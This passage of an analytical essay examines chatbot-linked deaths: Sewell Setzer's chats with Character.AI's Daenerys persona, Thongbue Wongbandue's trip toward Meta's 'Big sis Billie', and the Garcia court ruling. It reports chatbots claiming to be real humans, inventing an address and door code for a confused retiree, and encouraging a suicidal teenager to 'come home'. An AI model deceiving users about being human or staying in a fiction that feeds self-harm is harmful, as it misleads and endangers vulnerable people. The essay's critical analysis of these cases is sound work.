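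The notice was also too broad. In September 2023 Sewell told a persona called "Are-you-feeling-okay" that he might end his life. According to Barron, the persona replied with a plea not to do it and a suggestion that he talk to family or friends or call a suicide hotline. Sewell answered, "You really don't understand." This was some of the best advice he got on the app, and it appeared under the same notice that everything was made up. A user who believed the notice would have had to discount the suggestion to call a hotline too.

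The notice covered only the characters' messages. It did not indicate which of the user's messages were made up, and no separate channel gave the model that information.

Much else about the app undercut the disclaimer. While a reply was loading, the app showed three dots in a bubble, as an iPhone does when a person is typing. Characters stammered and wrote "uhm". The company advertised "AIs that feel alive" that could "hear you, understand you, and remember you". It emailed Sewell in January 2024 about a feature that gave the characters voices, and his mother's lawyers infer from the email that he used the feature.

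The complaint opens by alleging that AI developers deliberately build in human traits to blur fiction and reality. In Goffman's terms, this accuses the company of a fabrication. The disclaimer is evidence against that, since people who stage a deception don't usually post a notice about it. It is weaker evidence if the designers expected users to stop noticing it after the first day, as most people do with small print that never changes.

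The "therapist" personas were harder to reconcile with the disclaimer than the typing dots were. A dragon queen is obviously fictional, but a persona that presents itself as a "licensed CBT therapist" (cognitive behavioural therapy, a common treatment for anxiety and depression) makes a claim that people rely on in ordinary life. Early on, Sewell wrote to a therapist persona, "No one loves me or likes me." The message contains no stage direction or Targaryen name, and it reads like a sincere statement from a boy who wanted help. The company had reason to expect such messages. Co-founder Noam Shazeer said on a podcast in August 2023 that users often reported talking to "a video game character who is now my new therapist".

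Sewell's own chats are easy to confuse with the ones that lawyers produced later. The complaint names two mental health personas that he is known to have used, "Are You Feeling Lonely" and "Therapist". It also reproduces the profile of a "licensed CBT therapist" with 27.4 million chats, in screenshots from 30 August 2024, six months after he died. The lawyers state that he used this persona too and believe that his chats are among the 27.4 million, but they don't quote any.

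The best-known case of a chatbot claiming to be human also comes from a test. On 15 August 2024 a tester opened an account as a child who had turned 13 that day, and the app recommended a persona called "Mental Health Helper". The tester asked whether it was a real doctor and could help. The reply began, "Hello, yes I am a real person, I'm not a bot." The apparent child was asking about the real world, but the program answered in character, close to an on-screen notice that everything was made up.

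The test shows that a persona on the app could do this in the summer of 2024. The complaint alleges that many, if not most, of the characters insisted they were real when users asked. That would not be surprising, given how Shanahan and colleagues explain such answers, but a single exchange can't establish how common they were or what Daenerys would have answered. Neither the two *New York Times* articles nor the court's summary of the case quotes Sewell asking her if she was real. He may never have asked, perhaps because he knew the answer or was afraid of it.

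Roose tried the app and got similar conversations about depression and self-harm, with no safety message. His test deserves more weight than the lawyers' because he had no claim to prove. The app was showing some users a hotline notice by October 2024, but not in February, when Sewell died. It could interrupt a chat for other reasons. A pop-up about inappropriate content appeared eight times during the August test. The company has since rewritten the disclaimer to mention AI, and the Kentucky Attorney General notes that it was due to end open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025.

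### Did he think she was real?

Paragraph 173 of the complaint states that Sewell, like many children his age, lacked the maturity or mental capacity to understand that Daenerys "was not real". Roose seems to report the opposite, that Sewell knew Dany "wasn't a real person" and that no human was typing back. Both accounts rest on the same kinds of material, namely the chats, the journal and his mother's recollections. They conflict only if "real" means the same thing in each, so it helps to consider the four meanings separately.

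Sewell very probably knew that no person was typing. Roose doesn't say what convinced him of this, but the evidence supports it. Sewell talked to several of Daenerys's relatives on the same app and paid for faster responses. If the company is right about the edits, he also rewrote some of her messages. The complaint alleges that the company worked hard to convince him that the bots were real people, but it quotes no message in which he treats Daenerys as a human typing to him.

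Setzer's journal is the best evidence of whether he thought Daenerys had feelings. In an undated entry, which the complaint quotes in part, he wrote that he couldn't go a day without her, and that when they were apart they both "get really depressed and go crazy". A program of this kind does nothing between messages, so Daenerys could not have been depressed while he was away. The persona had, however, sent him messages that suggested such distress. One from late 2023 read, "I can't do this alone anymore." This was an ordinary line for a character in a romance, but by the time he wrote something similar in his journal, he seems to have been treating it as information about someone real.

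The journal is imperfect evidence of what he believed, because teenagers try out voices in journals and this one may have been partly an extension of the role-play. But no persona was there to answer him, and the entries mix Daenerys with ordinary life. In one he lists things he was grateful for, including "my life", "not being lonely" and "all my life experiences with Daenerys". In another he wrote "I have to remember that Dany loves me". People seldom remind themselves of things they have never doubted, so he may have been arguing with himself.

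The third meaning, that the program can do what it says, fits awkwardly. Sewell expected to go to Daenerys and doesn't seem to have expected her to turn up in Orlando. In his journal he describes her as waiting for him, and in the days after he lost his phone he wrote, "I will shift to Westeros today." According to Barron, his last entry repeats "I will shift" 29 times down a page. Teenagers on TikTok also use "shifting" to mean trying to move one's mind into another reality, often a fictional one, with the help of repeated phrases, and he may have picked up the word there.

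His mother believes he took the conversation literally and meant to join the chatbot in an alternate, virtual life, according to Law Commentary's *Popular App Character.AI Responsible for Florida Teen’s Death, Says Wrongful Death Lawsuit*. His journal supports her on the main point, though the place he named was Westeros, not the inside of an app. What he knew about language models didn't rule out this belief. He could accept that software wrote the messages and still hope that the Daenerys they described existed somewhere. The disclaimer didn't address that hope, and a label with the word "AI" in it wouldn't either.

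It is unclear how firmly he believed it. In his journal, he put the word "reality" in quotation marks, which could mean that he had accepted the idea or that he was only trying it out. He also managed a secret subscription, hunted for spare devices, and behaved normally enough that last weekend to reassure his mother. None of this suggests that he was confused about the world in general, and the reference to mental capacity in paragraph 173 goes too far. But Gendler's test of belief includes how a person acts on it, and by that test his actions on the last evening are hard to explain as play.

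Nobody disagrees on the fourth meaning, that Setzer's attachment was real. He lost interest in Formula 1 and in playing Fortnite with his friends, and wrote that he was hurting because he couldn't stop thinking about Daenerys.

So Roose's account and the complaint can both be right. Sewell probably knew that Daenerys was a chatbot and also believed, at least some of the time, that she loved him and was waiting for him.

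### "Come home"

A May 2025 court order contains the fullest public version of the last exchange, which Garcia also gave to the Senate. Sewell promised Daenerys that he would come home to her and told her he loved her. The chatbot called him Daenero and asked him to come home "as soon as possible". He wrote, "What if I told you I could come home right now?" The chatbot replied, "... please do my sweet king".

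Both *New York Times* articles quote this exchange but, understandably, leave out the name Daenero. The name is the clearest sign that the model was still producing dialogue for two characters. Earlier the same day Sewell had written that he missed his "baby sister", and the reply had called him "sweet brother", though the two were siblings only in the story.

In that story, "please do" is about the least surprising reply possible. Daenerys grows up in exile and longs for home in the series, and the chatbot had played her for months as a woman separated from her partner. In late 2023 Sewell apologised to her for taking so long and promised that everything would be okay once they were together, and the chatbot replied, "Just … come home."

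The court order includes another passage that seems to come from the same conversation, since it leads to the same demand that he ignore other women. In it, Sewell calls the world he is in cruel, promises to "keep living and trying to get back to you", and tells her not to hurt herself either. In this message, getting back to Daenerys is his reason for staying alive. Someone who read only the chat could have taken "come home" in February in the same hopeful sense.

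Sewell's side of the exchange looks different because we know what he wrote in his journal and what he did next. He had been without the Daenerys character for five days and had filled a page with "I will shift". When he wrote "I could come home right now", he was very likely sincerely stating what he was about to do, in words that he and the program had been using for a reunion in a story. He may also have been asking a question, since "What if I told you" leaves room for the other person to object, or at least to ask what he means.

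Searle's point that nothing in the wording marks a text as fiction applies here. On this reading, the system handled a sincere statement as the next line of a romance. Sewell may then have made the mistake people usually worry about, taking a chatbot's story for fact, and read an in-story "please do" as consent from someone who had understood him. Either of the two friends who write a romance by text message would have stopped at "right now" and asked whether the other was all right.

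Garcia told the Senate that the chatbot "urged him" to come home. That is a fair description, since the chatbot asked him to come "as soon as possible", but Sewell was the first to speak of coming home in their final exchange.

### When he said it openly

Earlier chats give some support to the idea of a misreading. Barron, who read previously unpublished chats, writes that Daenerys often tried to talk Sewell out of it when he used words such as "suicide", but told him to hurry when he wrote that he was trying to get to her.

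In the conversation Roose published, Sewell, as Daenero, wrote that he sometimes thought about killing himself. The chatbot, writing as Daenerys, described her eyes narrowing and her voice dropping to "a dangerous whisper" as she demanded to know why. Daenerys said that she wouldn't let him hurt himself or leave her, and that she would die if she lost him. Sewell replied with the stage direction "I smile" and suggested that they could die together and be free.

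The program did recognise the subject, in the sense that its output changed. But it handled the subject as a scene. The reason it offered him for staying alive was Daenerys's love, and that reason fails a boy who has come to think that she is waiting for him somewhere else. It didn't drop the character to tell him that it was a program and that he needed a person, which was the complaint Garcia made to the Senate. (She also testified that the platform had no mechanisms to protect him. The hotline suggestion from "Are-you-feeling-okay" is a partial exception, though it came from one persona's reply and not from any safeguard that covered Daenerys.)

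If the allegations are accurate, Sewell did not always get a better answer when he spoke openly about suicide. According to the complaint, Daenerys once asked him whether he had a plan, and he answered that he was considering something but wasn't sure that it would work or be painless. The persona replied that this was no reason not to go through with it. The lawyers also allege that the persona kept returning to suicide after he had raised it, and Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies* adds that it steered him back to "shifting" dimensions.

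Barron describes a chat in which Daenerys asks about a plan and Sewell gives one that could only happen in something like Westeros. This may well be the same conversation, in which case the model's reply was about a fantasy plot. That makes the reply easier to explain but no less dangerous. In the same chat, Sewell had written, as himself and not in character, that he hated himself and was disgusted by his face and body. These sincere statements were a few lines away from the in-story ones, so a system that had to treat the whole conversation as either sincere or fictional was bound to get part of it wrong.

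Some of the people who built Character.AI had encountered this problem at Google, where Shazeer and his co-founder, Daniel De Freitas, had led the engineering of an earlier chatbot called Meena. Former members of that team told Barron that it was easy to get Meena to respond properly when a user spoke plainly about suicide, but hard when the user was indirect, as depressed people often are. Meena's head of safety, Romal Thoppilan, wrote a memo on how the program should handle such cases, and later joined Character.AI. The former employees' account makes it difficult to call the misreading unforeseeable, but they spoke anonymously and about a different product, so it doesn't establish what Character.AI did about the problem.

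One of the lawyers' tests came close to reproducing it. In June 2024 a character and a tester posing as a 13-year-old discussed leaving the user's reality so that they could be together. The character expressed worry that this was too dangerous. When the tester wrote "I don't want to be here anymore", the character replied "y-yes .. come … come to my reality". The complaint treats the earlier hesitation as proof that the program recognised the danger. But the heroine of a romance conventionally hesitates just before she gives in, so I would not rely on the hesitation as evidence of recognition.

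The tester's sentence was much plainer than anything in Sewell's last exchange, and a separate program that scanned users' messages for signs of risk might have caught it. No sensible filter would have flagged the words "come home" alone, because lovers in stories often write them. They become alarming next to what he had written over the winter, and a friend who knew about those messages would have understood "right now" differently. It isn't known how much of the earlier conversation was still in the text the model worked from in February, but the company advertised characters that "remember you", and some of his old chats were still in the account for his mother to find.

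This interpretation depends on an incomplete record. In a September 2025 brief, the lawyers cite a further message that Sewell sent to the character minutes before he died, and call it the most significant evidence so far. The public copy redacts the message and what Shazeer said about it under oath. If the message is more talk of home, the model continued a story that Sewell no longer meant as fiction. If it mentions suicide plainly, the program received a clear statement at some point in those last minutes, and ambiguous language is largely ruled out as an excuse. When Garcia testified that month, her lawyers had read the message but she had not, because the company claimed it as a trade secret.

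## 2025: Thongbue Wongbandue and Meta's Big sis Billie

Thongbue Wongbandue's entire correspondence with a chatbot runs to about a thousand words. His family gave the transcript to Reuters to warn other people, and *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) draws on it and on interviews with his wife and daughter. The transcript is complete, whereas months are missing from the record of Sewell Setzer's conversations. The article quotes only about 150 words of it but summarises the whole conversation. It also reports the persona's answer when Wongbandue asked whether it was real. Nobody has published such an exchange from the other two cases.

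### 25 March

Wongbandue, whose friends called him Bue, was 76 and lived in Piscataway, New Jersey. He had come to the United States from Thailand speaking no English, and washed dishes to pay for a degree in electrical engineering. By the time he graduated, he had grown attached to kitchen work, and he rose to a job at the Four Seasons Restaurant in New York. In 2017, on his 68th birthday, he had a stroke. He recovered physically, but his family says he never regained the concentration to work as a chef, or even to cook at home. His social life outside the family shrank to Facebook, where he often sat up late writing to friends in Thailand.

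By early 2025 Wongbandue was having bouts of confusion and had recently got lost walking in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, booked a dementia screening, but the earliest available appointment was three months away. Accounts that call him cognitively impaired therefore rely on his family's observations rather than a diagnosis.

On the morning of 25 March he started packing to visit a friend in New York. Linda told him he didn't know anyone there any more, since he hadn't lived in the city for decades. He brushed off her questions about who the friend was, and she suspected that someone was luring him there to rob him. She put their daughter Julie on the phone, kept him busy with an errand to the hardware store, got him chatting to the neighbours and then hid his phone. By early evening their son had called the police. Linda says the officers told her they couldn't stop him from leaving,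 but they persuaded him to carry an Apple AirTag, a tracking device, in his jacket.

He set off for the station at a jog at 8:45 p.m. with a roller bag. The family watched the tracker move about two miles and stop beside a Rutgers University car park in New Brunswick. He had fallen in the dark and injured his head and neck, and he wasn't breathing when the ambulance arrived. He died on 28 March after three days on life support. The death certificate gives the cause as "blunt force injuries of the neck".

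The next day, his family went through his phone to find out who the friend was. They found no clue in his calls or texts, but at the top of his Messenger inbox was a chat with "Big sis Billie", who appeared to be an attractive young woman. Julie saw at once that it was an AI. "It's a what?" Linda asked. All through 25 March, the family had been warning Bue that he might be robbed, without knowing that the friend he planned to meet was a chatbot.

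### Meta's own character

Users build most of the chatbots on Meta's platforms from a template, but Meta itself created Billie. The company introduced Billie in autumn 2023 with the model and television personality Kendall Jenner, as one of 28 AI characters, many of them linked to athletes, rappers and influencers. Billie had Jenner's face and gave advice as "your ride-or-die older sister". Meta deleted the characters less than a year later, calling them a learning experience, but left a version of Billie running on Messenger. This version had a stylised picture of another dark-haired woman and kept the greeting "Hey! I'm Billie, your older sister and confidante."

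The new picture may have made a difference. People who recognised Jenner in 2023 could tell that "Billie" was a role, because a celebrity who uses someone else's name is usually acting. Users who saw a pretty stranger with the same script had no such clue, though Bue may not have recognised Jenner anyway. Meta declined to comment on his death but told Reuters that the character was not Jenner and did not claim to be her, although nobody had suggested that Bue thought he was going to meet Jenner.

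It is uncertain who wrote the characters of Pierre's Eliza and Sewell's Daenerys. In Billie's case, Meta wrote the persona, trained the chatbots, ran the messaging service and worded the warnings. It is less clear where the flirting came from, since Billie's greeting offers a sister and a confidante, not a girlfriend. It could have come from her hidden description, which isn't public, or from the way Meta trained its chatbots in general.

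### From "T" to a door code

Nobody knows how Bue came across Billie. His first message was the letter "T", apparently sent by mistake. According to Julie, every reply was "incredibly flirty" and ended with heart emojis.

At first Bue addressed Billie as his sister. He invited her to visit him in the United States, as people invite relatives, and promised her "a wonderful time that you will never forget". He seems to have thought that she lived abroad, like the friends he wrote to at night. Bue was therefore the first to suggest a visit, which is easy to miss because Horwitz later writes that the bot "proposed a real-life rendezvous".

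The program turned this into something else, replying that he was making it blush and asking whether he meant "a sisterly sleepover" or was hinting at something more. Bue's messages were often garbled, but he managed to convey that he had had a stroke, was confused, and liked her. These were probably the most important facts about him, and they were now part of the text the model was continuing. Nothing in the published replies suggests they made the program more careful.

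Bue then wrote, "I am not going to die before I meet you." The chatbot replied with a confession of feelings "beyond just sisterly love". This seems to have been more than he wanted, because he answered, "Well let wait and see .. let meet each other first, okay." The chatbot then asked whether it should come to Jersey "THIS WEEKEND".

He put that off and suggested going to her instead. The chatbot answered that she was only a 20-minute drive away and could leave her apartment door unlocked. Bue wrote that he was going to have a heart attack, asked whether she was kidding, and then asked her several times to assure him that she was "real". The chatbot replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!"

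He then asked where she lived. The program gave him 123 Main Street, Apartment 404, in New York City, with the door code BILLIE4U, and asked whether to expect a kiss when he arrived.

Bue wanted to meet, but the program supplied the romance, the weekend, the distance, the address and the code. It needed no plan to do this, because the most likely reply to a request for an address is an address, and 123 Main Street is the one Americans put on sample forms. A man who had lived in New York for years might have found that address odd and noticed that Manhattan is more than a 20-minute drive from Piscataway. The fraud victims whom Burgard and Schlembach interviewed often explained away such details. Bue may have done the same, or he may not have noticed them.

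### What he wanted to know

Horwitz quotes only the word "real" from Bue's repeated questions, so their exact wording isn't public. He asked them right after "are you kidding me", and he may have suspected that the woman didn't exist. Or he may have assumed she did and meant "real" as in "are you for real?", doubting the invitation as a man of 76 might when someone young and beautiful offers to leave her door unlocked.

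Which he meant hardly affects how we should judge the answer, because both questions were about the real world and the true answer to both was no. He was asking because he had to decide whether to go.

Bue's question is the clearest one asked outside the story in the three cases. He asked it in plain words more than once, then asked for an address and tried to go there. Pierre's question about saving the planet may have been an offer instead, and Sewell wrote about coming home in the language of the story he shared with the chatbot.

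Bue's mistake was also simpler than Pierre's or Sewell's. They very probably knew that no human was typing, and their other beliefs were hard to correct with a label. Bue appears to have believed that a woman lived in an apartment and would open the door. The chatbot could have contradicted this in one line by saying that Billie was a computer program and nobody would be there.

Julie thinks that such an answer would probably have deterred him, and asked Horwitz, "Why did it have to lie?" If a lie requires an intention to deceive, the program may not have told one. As Shanahan and colleagues explained, "yes" is simply what a character like Billie would answer. The order of the messages supports Julie's view, since he asked for the address only after the program had said yes. On the other hand, he held out all day against his wife, daughter, son and at least two police officers, and a confused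 man can forget a correction. But his family hadn't read the program's promise, so they couldn't contradict it and could only tell him that the trip was unwise.

### The notice, the label and the check mark

Meta had put two signs of a program on the screen, alongside others that suggested a person.

| What Bue could see | What it suggested | Its weakness as a signal |
|---|---|---|
| A notice at the top of the chat: "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate." | A program | Billie's first few messages pushed it off the screen |
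| The letters "AI" under her name | A program | They were in smaller type than the name, and the reader had to know what they meant |
| A blue check mark beside her picture | A person | It vouched for the account, not for a woman behind it |
| Her place in his inbox, just above his family and friends | A person | Messenger listed people and programs together |
| "I'm REAL", an address and a door code | A person | All of it was false |

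The blue check mark stayed in view throughout the conversation. Meta says that it signals an authentic profile. A later Reuters article, on the Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, notes that the company also sells a "Meta Verified" badge that includes an identity check, so users have good reason to think that a blue check mark means somebody has checked who the account holder is. Billie's check mark was accurate only in the narrow sense that the account was the official one for Big sis Billie, a fictional character.

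Alison Lee, who used to work in Meta's Responsible AI division, told Horwitz that putting chatbots among direct messages "adds an extra layer of anthropomorphization", because people have learned to treat that space as personal. This must have been especially true for Bue, because for much of the year his contact with most of his friends was also only text on a screen. He found Billie in the same place he talked to them, whereas Pierre and Sewell each had to open an app full of chatbots.

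Meta's notice would have been weak even if it had stayed on screen. It mentioned AI, which Character.AI's disclaimer did not, but it lacked that disclaimer's statement that everything was made up. The warning that "some may be inaccurate" implies that the rest are accurate, and it suits an assistant that gets dates wrong. Someone who took it seriously might have double-checked the apartment number without doubting that the woman existed. "Generated by AI" also doesn't strictly rule out a real woman, since many people now use software to write their messages.

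### Was he ever playing?

Bue may have joined in a pretence. The best evidence is that he called Billie his sister, although she wasn't, and the woman in the picture looked too young to be his big sister. Make-believe often begins when one player proposes a role and the other accepts it. If that happened here, Bue entered a fictional frame almost at once, and the romance changed the story within it.

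"Sister" may also have been a courtesy, since Thai speakers commonly use the words for older and younger siblings to address friends and even strangers, and he spent his evenings writing to people in Thailand. Or he may have been confused enough to take her for a relative. His invitation to visit him in the United States fits either explanation at least as well as it fits a game.

His later messages are much harder to read as play. When the chatbot declared its love, he wanted to meet first and see. That treats the meeting as a test of whether the feelings were genuine, a strange request if the meeting were only another scene. He also told the chatbot about his stroke, and Horwitz reports that he never expressed a wish for romantic role-play or initiated intimate physical contact. On 25 March he spent the whole day trying to leave for an address, which by Gendler's test for belief means he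 believed someone was there.

So he may have played at being brother and sister for a message or two, but that doesn't show that he agreed to a romance, let alone to treat directions to an apartment as part of one.

### "I'm REAL" as a line in a story

The reply can still be defended in part. Billie's name had "AI" under it, and she is a character who, in her fictional world, can blush and open her door. Readers have written letters to Sherlock Holmes at Baker Street, and nobody blames Conan Doyle for that. Many adults enjoy romantic role-play with a chatbot, and if they teasingly ask a persona whether she is real, they don't want an explanation of language models.

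But Conan Doyle didn't write back to confirm that Holmes was real and would be at home. The chatbot's reply was harmless only if Bue, who had told the program that he was confused, understood it as a line of dialogue. To do so, he had to read the notice before it scrolled away, in a language he had learned as an adult, and remember it. He had to know that a program could flirt, which his wife, a retired nurse with no reported confusion, had not known. He also had to give the small "AI" label more weight than the check mark, and conclude that an emphatic "yes" to a serious question was not an answer to it.

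A healthy, well-informed user would also have trouble at that last step. If everything Billie writes is part of the story, nobody can find out from Billie whether there is a story. Bue asked whether she was real, as a careful person would when a stranger's offer looks too good. His question was useless as a check, because a persona that stays in character gives the same answer whether or not the user knows it is a persona.

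Users who are teasing have a legitimate but small interest in the chatbot staying in character, since a short out-of-character answer interrupts their immersion only for a moment. Without that answer, someone in Bue's position may set out for the station. The case for answering out of character is even stronger once the conversation has moved on to a weekend and a place, because by then there is good evidence that the question might not be a tease.

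### What Meta's rules allowed

Meta's rulebook for its chatbots, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", was more than 200 pages long and set out what staff and contractors should accept when they built and trained the company's AI products. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries a second Reuters investigation, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. The rules described what was permissible, not necessarily what was "ideal or even preferable".

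Meta's guidelines permitted romantic role-play with adults, and romantic or sensual conversations with children. They also permitted false information, such as telling someone that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer by poking the stomach with quartz crystals, because Meta had "no policy requirement for information to be accurate". Horwitz found nothing in the document that barred chatbots from telling users they were real people or proposing to meet them.

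A summary above one printing of the article puts this more strongly, saying the guidelines "allow bots to claim they're real". The gap in the guidelines could mean that Meta approved of such claims or that it never considered them. But the guidelines were detailed enough to suggest that a chatbot deflect a request for a topless picture of Taylor Swift by drawing her with an enormous fish. It therefore seems a little unlikely that nobody at Meta had considered how a flirtatious persona should answer "are you real?"

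Meta's standards allowed a chatbot to write an article alleging that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection, a claim Meta called "verifiably false", but only if the chatbot added a statement that the claim was untrue. The general warning at the start of a chat wasn't enough in that example, and the specific falsehood needed its own label. The same principle would have helped Bue, but the standards didn't require a label on "I'm REAL", which was just as false. Perhaps the difference is that a false article can injure someone outside the chat, who may sue, while "I'm REAL" misleads the customer.

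Current and former employees told Horwitz that the policies reflected Meta's push to get people to use its chatbots more. Two of them said that in 2024 meetings Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, scolded managers for rolling out digital companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment on this. Chai's researchers had complained of "bland" replies for much the same commercial reason. These accounts fit better with people who wanted livelier flirting and gave little thought to who might be using the chatbots than with a fabrication in Goffman's sense. A fabrication would require that someone at Meta wanted users to take Billie for a woman, and none of the accounts shows that.

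After Reuters sent its questions in August 2025, Meta removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic role-play with children. Andy Stone, a spokesman, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and admitted that the company had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta kept the provisions on false information and on romantic role-play with adults. It declined to share the revised document or explain why its chatbots could claim to be real people. Removing the passages on children was plainly right, but Bue was 76, and none of the changes Meta announced that month would have affected his conversation with the chatbot.

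### The follow-up tests

About four months after Bue died, a Reuters reporter chatted with Big sis Billie and other Meta personas. The personas moved from small talk to questions about the reporter's love life, and routinely offered themselves as love interests unless the reporter firmly rebuffed them. They often suggested meeting in person without prompting, and assured the reporter that they were real people.

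Horwitz doesn't say how many chats there were or how often each behavior occurred, and as a reporter on this story he was looking for problems. Still, the tests undercut the idea that the program would have behaved well without Bue's garbled messages. They also suggest that Billie's script wasn't the main source of the romance, since other characters behaved in the same way. And they show how firm a refusal had to be. Bue's "let wait and see" was a polite refusal, and the program responded by proposing to visit.

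Billie invited the reporter to Blu33, a real rooftop bar near Penn Station in Manhattan, and recommended its views of the Hudson. Naming a real bar is arguably worse than giving the address 123 Main Street, because a suspicious user who looked up the bar would have found it and might well have taken that as proof that the rest was true.

### Letters, but no finding

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public lawsuit over Bue's death and no public official finding on the chatbot's part in it. Politicians reacted quickly to the Reuters articles, but mostly to the passages about children. In August 2025, the National Association of Attorneys General (2025) published a letter in which 44 attorneys general said they were "uniformly revolted" by those passages. Senator Markey urged Meta to bar minors from its chatbots. The US Virgin Islands sued Meta that December, but its Department of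 Justice's *V.I. Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Meta to Protect Children* describes a case about young users and fraudulent advertising.

The Iowa Attorney General (2025) and colleagues from other states, 42 attorneys general in all according to WRNJ Radio, listed Bue's death first among the harms in another letter, dated 9 December 2025. They wrote to 13 companies, including Meta, Chai and Character.AI, and quoted "I'm REAL" as an example of a chatbot passing itself off as human. They called such messages "delusional outputs", a term that attributes the delusion to the chatbot's text rather than to the user, and warned that the companies might be breaking state law. Among other things, they asked for warnings that stay permanently on the screen where the user types, which Meta had not done with Billie's notice.

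The letter matters as a demand, but its account of Bue's death cites Reuters and adds no new evidence. Morristown Minute, a local news site, reported that the chatbot "allegedly" convinced him it was a real woman. OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, makes the stronger claim that the system "directly contributed" to the death, but it is labeled "AI generated" and carries a warning not to report it as the OECD's official view.

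Horwitz and his colleague Engen Tham won a Pulitzer Prize in 2026 for their reporting on Meta. Their work remains almost the only source on the case. There has been no lawsuit, so no court has made Meta produce Billie's hidden description, explain how it trained the chatbot to flirt, or count how many other people asked for its address.

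## 2024 to 2026: the defence that it was fiction, in court

Of the three deaths, only Sewell Setzer's has led to a public court ruling on a chatbot company's responsibility. In January 2025 Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, asked a federal court in Orlando to dismiss his mother's lawsuit. It argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all her claims, and in its briefs it compared the app's characters to those in video games.

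A judge considering a motion to dismiss hears no evidence. She assumes that the complaint's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would give the plaintiff a legal claim. The complaint alleged that Sewell did not know Daenerys was invented, so the company could not dispute this at that stage and needed an argument that would succeed even if it were true.

### A right to hear from Daenerys

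The company relied on its users' rights and claimed none for the chatbots. Bomboy (2025), in *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, quotes its argument that listeners have a right to receive speech "regardless of its source". The company also cited Justice Antonin Scalia's remark in *Citizens United*, a 2010 Supreme Court case on election spending, that the First Amendment is about speech, not speakers. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, a sympathetic account from an American think tank, explains that this approach is appealing because a court need not decide whether the chatbot or its makers are speaking.

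The approach also suits fiction. Most people who write to Daenerys presumably know that she is invented and want to see what she says next. If one family can win damages over her lines, the company may withdraw her from everyone or make her dull. In *Zamora v. Columbia Broadcasting System* (1979), a suit that blamed television violence for a boy's crime, a federal court in Florida similarly did not want especially sensitive viewers to limit what everyone else could watch.

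According to Courthouse News, the motion cited suits that blamed suicides on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and on the game Dungeons & Dragons. "The medium makes no difference," wrote Jonathan Blavin, the company's lawyer. Both suits failed. In the Osbourne case, *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeal court reasoned that sensible listeners do not take lyrics as literal orders. In *Watters v. TSR* (1989), a federal judge in Kentucky held that the First Amendment protected Dungeons & Dragons even if its publisher only meant to entertain.

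Dungeons & Dragons is a better comparison than Osbourne's song, which was the same for everybody and didn't reply to its listeners. The game's players speak as characters and make up the story as they go, as Sewell did. But TSR sold rulebooks, and the other players were people who could notice that a friend was in trouble and stop the game, whereas on Character.AI the other player was the company's own program.

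The company also argued that its app was a service that delivered ideas, not a product, and so strict product liability did not apply. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. AEI notes that a California judge had accepted a similar argument about social media in 2023.

### "Defendants cannot have it both ways"

Garcia's lawyers replied that speech requires a person who means something by it. They cited *Miles v. City Council of Augusta*, a case about a cat named Blackie. His owners had trained him to make sounds like human speech, took contributions from the public, and objected on free-speech grounds to buying a business licence. The appeals court wrote that Blackie was not a "person" and had no constitutional rights, and added that he could clearly speak for himself. Character Technologies dismissed this, with some justification,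 as three cursory sentences in a humorous footnote that did not deal with listeners at all.

Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* summarises a more serious version of the argument. Garcia's lawyers argued that listeners' rights derive from those of a human speaker, and that none of the individuals in the case had claimed the chatbot's words as their own. They likened the program to a parrot and described its messages as "probabilistic computations".

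The defence has a gap because the company wanted the protection that authors get but did not name an author. On Searle's account, fiction needs an author who openly pretends, and that pretence excuses the false statements. The company could have named the user who made the Daenerys persona, the staff who trained the model, or Sewell, who wrote his own side of the dialogue and apparently edited some of the chatbot's.

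The parrot argument creates a problem for Garcia too. If the messages meant nothing, it is harder to explain how they harmed her son. She has to answer that he found meaning in them anyway, and that the company designed the app so that he would.

Much of her complaint is about that design. She alleges that the product was built to blur fiction and reality, with characters that stammer, insist they are real people or claim to be licensed therapists. Garcia later told the Senate that Noam Shazeer, the company's co-founder, had boasted on podcasts that the app would "replace your mom". Stories are not usually promoted as replacements for a parent, so the boast weakens the comparison with a fantasy game.

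### Why the judge was "not prepared"

Judge Anne Conway signed her 49-page order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* on 20 May 2025. She first agreed with the company that it could assert its users' right to receive speech, just as the Supreme Court had let a beer seller defend the rights of young men whom Oklahoma barred from buying beer. But users have this right only if the chatbot's output is speech, so she still had to address whether it was.

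The company had called the output "pure speech" and relied on analogies with video games and social media. Conway thought it had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech at all. She wrote that the decision depended on *how* the app resembled those media, which the company had not shown. The Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through devices such as characters, dialogue and plot.

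Conway then turned to a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about how social media companies remove posts. Barrett wrote that if a company writes an algorithm to remove posts that take a particular position, the algorithm carries out a human choice about what to express. She was less sure this holds if the owners ask an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leave it to work out what is hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the work of such a tool "at this stage", and was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech".

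That wording leaves the question open. Conway supported it with an earlier decision in which a judge had declined to dismiss claims at an early stage of a case without binding authority. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, a page by Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing the parents, overstates her ruling when it reports that she "correctly concluded" that chatbot outputs do not reflect the human intent that speech requires. She partly agreed with the company on intent, accepting that the test Garcia's lawyers proposed was meant for conduct, such as burning a flag. She asked whether the output was expressive but did not decide.

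The company could have relied more on the defence that the chats were fiction. Sewell's chats had characters, dialogue and a plot of sorts. People had also shaped the output by describing the persona and training the model that played it. It is hard to say how many such choices make a reply expressive. Barrett also wondered about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts they will like, and Chai's method of picking replies is close to that.

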